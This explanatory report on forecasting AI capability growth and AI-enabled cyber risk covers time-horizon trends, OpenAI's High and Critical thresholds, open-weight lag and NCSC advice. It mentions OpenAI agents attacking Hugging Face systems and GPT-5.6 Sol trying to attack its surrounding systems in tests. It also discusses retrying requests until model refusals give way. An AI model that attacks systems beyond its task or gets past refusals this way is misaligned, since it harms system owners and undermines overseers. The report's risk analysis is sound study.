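In spring 2026, seven or eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved nearly all of AISI's 8-to-12-hour tasks on every attempt, so both forecast dates look far too late.

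The comparison is rough, though, because AISI fits its trend to several models, any of which may be above or below the line. If the line was at 32 minutes in September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 was one doubling behind it, and the forecast date should be 4.7 months earlier. The target is also debatable, since some of the long tasks take eight hours rather than 12. Going from 32 minutes to eight hours takes 3.9 doublings, or about 18 months, which moves the date to spring 2027, still about a year late.

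There were also only six long tasks. Even if a model solves all six, the Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 61% to 100%, so its true 80% horizon could be below 12 hours. Some tasks may take an expert less time than AISI estimated.

The error still helps in judging how wide a forecast's range should be. AISI's range for the doubling time, 4.1 to 5.0 months, would have given a forecast wait of 23 to 27 months. That range reflects the choice of models in the fit, but not a possible change in the trend. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

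### Four choices that move the date

Malo and colleagues extended METR's trend in the same way in October 2026, fitting one line to the best models since 2023 and another to the best models since 2019. Their results show how much a forecast depends on the forecaster's choices.

| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
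| Working month (167 hours), 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Changing only the start of the data window moves these dates by 11 to 31 months. The trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. Malo and colleagues give an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for reaching a working month at 50% success. The longer trend gives November 2028, well outside that interval, because the interval covers only variation in the selection of models within one window. It also leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

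A trend fitted to recent data reflects current methods, but it uses fewer models and may catch a temporary burst of progress. A trend fitted to a longer period includes models that worked very differently from today's. Neither is correct in general, so it makes sense to calculate both and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

The success level matters about as much. The best model in METR's data has a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the same curve held at higher levels, its horizon at 99% would be about three minutes, but nobody has measured that. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether horizons at those levels will keep growing. He also calls 50% a low bar. That is true for a payroll system, where somebody has to catch every mistake, but 50% may be enough for an attacker who can easily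 try again.

A forecaster also has to decide whether the line on a logarithmic chart is straight or bends upwards. For example, if the doubling time starts at 4.7 months, it stays constant on a straight line, while on a line that bends upwards each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before.

| Number of doublings | Straight line | Bending curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 19 months |
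| 10 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 20 | 94 months | 41 months |

The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first five doublings, since a few unusually good models could account for the difference. After that they diverge quickly. The bending curve fits any number of doublings into 47 months, which implies an infinite horizon on a particular date. No real trend can do that on a fixed set of tasks, so the curve must become inaccurate before then.

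There is some evidence that the trend is bending upward. Greenblatt estimated that METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. A single speedup could produce similar numbers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models. If that was a one-time change, the best forecast is a straight line at the new, faster rate. If AI is now speeding up its own development, a curve that keeps bending upward may be better, at least for a while.

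The fourth choice is whether to test the method before using it. In a held-out check, the forecaster sets aside the most recent results, fits the trend to the older ones, and compares its predictions with the results set aside. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the horizons of the best models of 2023 and 2024, then compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. At a doubling time of 129 days, that gap is nearly eight months of progress.

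In this check, a straight line through recent data underestimated progress in 2025 and early 2026. The next such forecast may not be too low, and part of the gap between forecast and results may come from the selection of models or from METR's change of tasks.

METR's November 2026 results allow a second, rougher check on Malo and colleagues' trends, which use data only up to April. The faster trend predicted that in December 2026 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working week. If the second-hand report of METR's figures is right, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had already reached that level. If so, the faster trend was about three months late and the longer one more than a year late. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two sets of horizons may not be fully comparable.

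### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

All these forecasts concern benchmark tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam measured how far they exceed what models do in real research. He found, from data on how OpenAI and Google staff use agents, that the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with 80% success.

Naam compared these figures with an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise on the index, so people use the index to estimate horizons for newer models. The estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI's model, 33 times the company's internal figure, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times its figure. AI 2027's original scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

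The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two length bands, which we can use to check the 16-minute figure. METR's formula relating task length to success converts these rates into time horizons, if we assume every task lies at the logarithmic midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
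| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The result for October matches Naam's figure, but this is partly luck, because he raised his estimate to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and because two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve. Still, agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 80% horizon clearly can't be several hours.

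Whether the gap is growing, as Naam also argues, depends on the success level. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, that would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. The internal figures therefore fell further behind at 80%, as Naam says. But the implied 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the rates that METR and AISI have found on their benchmarks.

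One explanation is that agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at certain kinds of work, whatever the length. OpenAI's breakdown fits this. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a quarter of all requests are for work that agents can't yet do, the overall success rate can't reach 80% even on very short tasks.

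The company's figures also have weaknesses. According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI-based program judges whether each task succeeded, and the published rates leave out uncertain cases. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting those tasks as full successes would make the agents look more independent than they are.

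Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. The success rate could also understate progress if, as agents improve, researchers trust them with harder problems of the same length.

### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If experts were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a short horizon in one workplace doesn't contradict a long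 one on METR's tasks.

A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every 4.7 months, real work would reach each milestone only about two years after the benchmark did. The delay would be much longer if horizons at 80% reliability kept growing as slowly as OpenAI's figures imply, so the dispute depends largely on how reliable an agent has to be before it changes the pace of research. An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of work when a researcher can quickly check the result, start several attempts at once and keep the best.

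The most serious evidence against Naam's view is METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Agents as limited as Naam suggests should hardly have been able to cause it. Naam replies that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. That could be true even if, as METR believes, training compute wasn't the cause, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question because parts of METR's report are redacted.

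METR's newest tests give Naam some support. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore continue for some time without models improving equally at choosing what to work on.

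Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be taken to describe work inside an AI company, and the companies' data are good evidence for this. His claim about growth is weaker because it rests on a few months of figures from one company, since Google has published figures for only one period, and OpenAI's results at 50% success don't support it.

### Stating a forecast

A forecast is useful only if people can later tell whether it was right. The steps below use METR's time horizons as an example, but they work for any measured trend.

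1. Name the quantity, the success level and whoever will publish the result. Here the event is the release of the first public model to which METR gives a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours, a working month.
2. Start from a fitted line instead of the latest model, and say which data it uses. Malo and colleagues' trend since 2023 gives September 2027.
3. Set the late end of the range with a slower but reasonable choice. The trend since 2019 gives November 2028.
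4. Set the early end with the size of past errors. In the held-out check, models were typically about eight months ahead of the line, which gives January 2027.
5. Attach a probability to the range. This takes judgement, because no formula accounts for a new training method, a long pause in development or a shortage of chips.
6. Write down what would prove the forecast wrong, and what would leave it undecided. If METR has no tasks long enough to measure a working month, or can't settle how to treat cheating, the forecast is undecided and shouldn't count as a success.

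The finished forecast might read: "There is a 75% chance that the first public model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours, as measured by METR, will come out between January 2027 and November 2028, most likely around September 2027. If METR can measure horizons of that length and no such model has come out by the end of February 2028, the trend since 2023 no longer holds."

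## From measured capability to estimated risk

Even a correct forecast of what models can do is not enough to estimate how much harm will follow. For an AI-assisted cyberattack to cause damage, an attacker has to get access to a capable model, get past the target's real defences, and then do something harmful. A risk estimate needs evidence about each step, and capability tests provide only some of it.

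### From a test score to expected harm

A simple estimate multiplies the steps together:

expected harm per year = groups that want to attack × share with access to a capable model × attempts per group × chance of success × average damage

Suppose 1,000 groups want to attack companies in some country, and 10% of them can use a capable model without effective safeguards. Each of these 100 groups makes 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000 on average. That makes 40 successful attacks and $20 million in damage a year. If a better model doubles the success rate, the damage doubles. If half of the groups get access instead of a tenth, the damage rises fivefold, even with the same model.

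Real estimates are much rougher, partly because the factors affect each other. For example, attacks that are cheaper to carry out may attract new groups. The average loss per attack can also depend on a few disasters. If 39 of the 40 attacks cost victims $100,000 each and one costs $16.1 million, the total is still $20 million.

| Step | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Two models took over Zero Energy in every finished run | One simulated network, with no defenders |
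| Access | Tests of refusals, comparisons of open-weight and closed models | Developers mostly test their own safeguards |
| Actor with intent | Investigations of real campaigns | They cover only the attackers somebody noticed |
| Success against real defences | Known break-ins as a share of targets | Nobody knows how many break-ins went unnoticed |
| Damage | Official counts of serious incidents | They don't show what AI added |

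The evidence on capability is the strongest, but according to Mathur, AISI itself warns that important barriers remain between its test and a real attack.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying AISI had tested a pre-release version and the public one has stricter safeguards. This reply is about access and doesn't dispute what the model can do. How much the safeguards help depends partly on how often an attacker can try again. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so someone who keeps trying may lose access before succeeding.

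NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale. In the formula, that mainly means more attempts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often test models without specifying which attackers they have in mind. He proposes describing attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details change what a test result means, because an experienced espionage group would know how to use an administrator's password hash and a beginner might not.

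A model may also attack without any malicious person involved, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to harm, and tested it by giving models very hard security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulated attacks on software suppliers, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence about behaviour in another.

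Evidence about real defences comes mostly from ordinary attacks. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote service. Zero Energy had no users to trick, and its router error let the models skip the outer machines, so the test provides little evidence about these entry methods.

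Damage is the hardest part to estimate. Official figures such as the NCSC's mostly count incidents rather than losses.

### What passing and failing can show

Failing a test can be good evidence that a model is harmless, even when passing it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models could help a beginner carry out a serious attack, and all 1,000 take an easy test of security knowledge. Nearly every dangerous model passes, but so do most of the harmless ones, because the knowledge is common.

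| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 98 | 2 |
| 900 harmless models | 630 | 270 |

Before the test, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to 0.7% (2 in 272) if the model fails and rises only to 13% (98 in 728) if it passes. Failing can therefore help rule out a danger, but passing the test, or a professional exam in security or chemistry, does little to establish one.

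On a hard, realistic test, by contrast, success is more informative than failure. A model that takes over a well-protected network has shown a dangerous skill, but one that fails might have succeeded with more tokens or a better scaffold. The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That goes a little too far for easy tests, since failing one gives some reassurance if the model failed because it lacked the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a model can't seem harmless by declining to answer.

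The test also has to cover something an attacker needs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on one set of questions about fixing laboratory experiments and above the median expert on another set about viruses. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards despite these mixed results.

Easy tests stop being useful for ruling out danger once every new model passes them. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang, the company warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

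### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Capability thresholds turn test results into decisions. OpenAI sets its own in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, it has two levels.

| Level | What a model can do |
|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation |
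| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone |

OpenAI's models approached the High threshold quickly. Their score on the company's capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI judged its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High but expected later models to cross the threshold soon.

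On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability. It had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently. It used a different test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three.

The newer model and GPT-5.2-Codex had the same capture-the-flag score. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, yet it scored 87% on the consistency test and the newer model scored 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the two models differed by about three attempts out of 102. The third test may have separated them better, but a small difference in performance can determine which rules apply.

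OpenAI called strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests leave out factors such as active defenders. It had no proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do what the definition describes, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

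The next step followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, less than seven months after the company's first High model.

This time, OpenAI had more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

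Whether this meets the definition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy result came three months later and is evidence that the models meet the second half of the definition, since they got only a goal and had to find their own route. But the test was a simulation without defenders. The case for Critical is good, though someone reading the definition more strictly could still have rejected it.

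The definitions may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Limits on development and release

At the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards apply during development as well as after release. The company had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

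When OpenAI released Astra, it restricted the model's advanced security skills to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Automated monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

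In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra made for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI also rates this version Critical. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that, to get access, organisations have to prove their identity and pass a review of their security practices and intended use. Individual researchers need an invitation, identity checks and a physical security key. The magazine adds that even this model solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests of current software.

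These restrictions affect only the access step in the risk chain. They can be very effective for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Zhang notes that nobody has really tested whether such policies hold up under commercial pressure.

Other large developers also promise specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability level. Google DeepMind introduced such thresholds in 2024 as "Critical Capability Levels", which are different from OpenAI's Critical level. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its security skills, whereas OpenAI released Astra widely and restricted some of its uses. Anthropic's approach gives attackers less opportunity to bypass restrictions, but it also keeps the model from people who would use it for work unrelated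 to security.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A developer or a government that tests models at fixed intervals can calculate how much may change in between. The formula for yearly growth also works for other gaps. With a doubling time of D months, a gap of g months multiplies the time horizon by

2^(g ÷ D)

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for security tasks, 8 months and 4.7 months, give these results:

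| Gap between assessments | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

If assessments are six months apart, a one-hour horizon would grow between them to about 1 hour 40 minutes on the slower trend and 2 hours 25 minutes on the faster one. To keep the horizon from growing by more than a factor of 1.5 between assessments on the faster trend, the tester would have to repeat them every two and three-quarter months.

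A longer horizon doesn't raise risk by the same factor, since the other steps in the chain may not change. Progress also comes in jumps when developers release new models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra did in September. An organisation that assessed the best models in July and again in January would have relied on an outdated result for about four months. Testing each major model before release, and again after any substantial update, is safer than testing at fixed intervals.

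### The open-weight lag

Restrictions on a closed model limit access to its skills only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar ones. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, based on two kinds of test described in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The institute first gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models were further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of nearly seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for security.

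The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards hindered the testing very little. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied.

AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But the comparison dates from the summer and can't show whether open models will catch up as quickly with the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview in April. Zhang cites a longer Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year for the general gap.

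If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's security skills between January and April 2027. With a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, the date would be July. The NCSC also expects this during 2027, according to Help Net Security. All these dates assume that the recent past is a good guide, and the two-model comparison behind the estimate is weak evidence.

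After such a release, the developer can't ban users or withdraw the model. Criminals would still have to run it, but most ARTEX users already chose cheap models without safeguards and would probably use a better one.

A lag of four to seven months also gives defenders with the best closed models an advantage. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the closed models' horizon would be 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open models'. Defenders benefit only if they use that advantage before open models catch up.

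### What the NCSC advised in December 2026

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to review their risk assessments and to treat any from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the most exposed networks are those that don't meet the government-backed security standards Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework.

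The advice makes sense in terms of the risk chain. In 2025, a company could reasonably have assumed that few attackers had the skill or patience to link many small weaknesses in its network. In a typical run on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra linked many such weaknesses for $168. The company's old estimate of what a break-in would cost it may still be right, but its estimate of how many people could carry one out is probably too low.

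Besides removing unnecessary internet connections, fixing flaws within hours and watching continuously for intruders, the NCSC told organisations to:

- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them
- use passkeys, which replace passwords and are much harder to steal, and a second login check where passkeys aren't available
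- protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledges none of these measures is new but says the urgency is new. Most of them work against both human and AI attackers, so an organisation can adopt them before it knows how dangerous the models are. Fixing flaws within hours is the hardest, because somebody first has to write a fix. An organisation that can't update quickly will benefit more from disconnecting systems, which also protects against undiscovered flaws.

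### Safeguards before proof of harm

Some officials and developers think the pace of progress justifies safeguards before anyone has proved that a model causes harm. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has called for "strong safeguards" and real-time oversight "from the outset", according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). Liz Kendall, a UK minister quoted in Computer Weekly, wants the country to plan for capabilities to grow rapidly over the next year.

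Events in 2026 mostly support taking precautions before harm is proven. OpenAI's precautionary decision in February looks sensible because a much stronger model followed within seven months. Proof of harm tends to arrive late, since yearly statistics like the NCSC's don't include the most recent attacks. A government that waited for clear damage in the statistics might act only after an open-weight model had made the same skills available to everyone.

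But safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin, and false alarms interrupt defenders' work. A rule that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a danger could cover every strong model from now on, since no test can show that a model is completely safe. Whoever writes such a rule needs to state what evidence would allow the developer to relax it.

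The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake can't be reversed. OpenAI can loosen its restrictions on Astra if they prove excessive, but a developer who publishes a model's parameters can't take them back.

### Counting only the added risk

A different view is that risk assessment should focus on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This is the right measure for judging a particular release, because withholding a new model would achieve little if criminals could do the same damage with a network scanner and an older model. The NCSC's view that the AI attack tools of 2026 gave attackers no new capability lends this position some support.

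But a model can add a lot of harm without providing any new technique. In the invented example, 100 groups with a capable model made 20 attempts each and did $20 million in damage. If they could manage only five attempts each without it, at the same success rate, they would do $5 million in damage, so the model adds $15 million entirely by saving them work. The 2025 espionage campaign fits this description.

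Choosing the baseline is also hard. Zhang points out that such comparisons need a shared idea of what would have happened otherwise, which researchers often lack. If each new model adds 20% to the risk compared with the one before, every release looks minor, but five of them multiply the risk by about 2.5. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would show the total increase. Testers could measure marginal risk more directly by having similar people work on the same simulated network, some with the new model and some with only older tools.

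### Whether defenders gain more in the long run

OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Its spending on this includes $10 million in credits for developers of defensive tools, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Defenders have the advantage of seeing their own code, and New Zealand's NCSC notes that they can check it with AI before anyone uses it. They also often get the best models first. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, so defenders of a program that changes slowly might eventually run out of serious flaws to fix.

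That point still seems some way off. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, months after Mythos Preview's large scan of the same browser. They also used the model to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, which they now have to check.

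Attackers need only one flaw that still works, and Zhang reports early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The outcome depends largely on two lengths of time. Defenders come out ahead on a given flaw if

time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < time until attackers can find and use it

If attackers have to wait for open-weight models, defenders have roughly four to seven months to find flaws, fix them and get the updates installed. Google can do this for Chrome well within that time, but many volunteer-run projects can't, judging by the thousands of reported flaws that Anthropic still lists without a known fix. An old machine that nobody updates stays vulnerable indefinitely.

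So defenders of well-maintained software may already be gaining more than attackers, while organisations with neglected systems are becoming easier targets. The long-run argument is plausible for both groups only if the neglected systems are eventually replaced, which better models can't do on their own. Meanwhile, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Power and water companies run many of the oldest systems, so they have the least time for the balance to improve.
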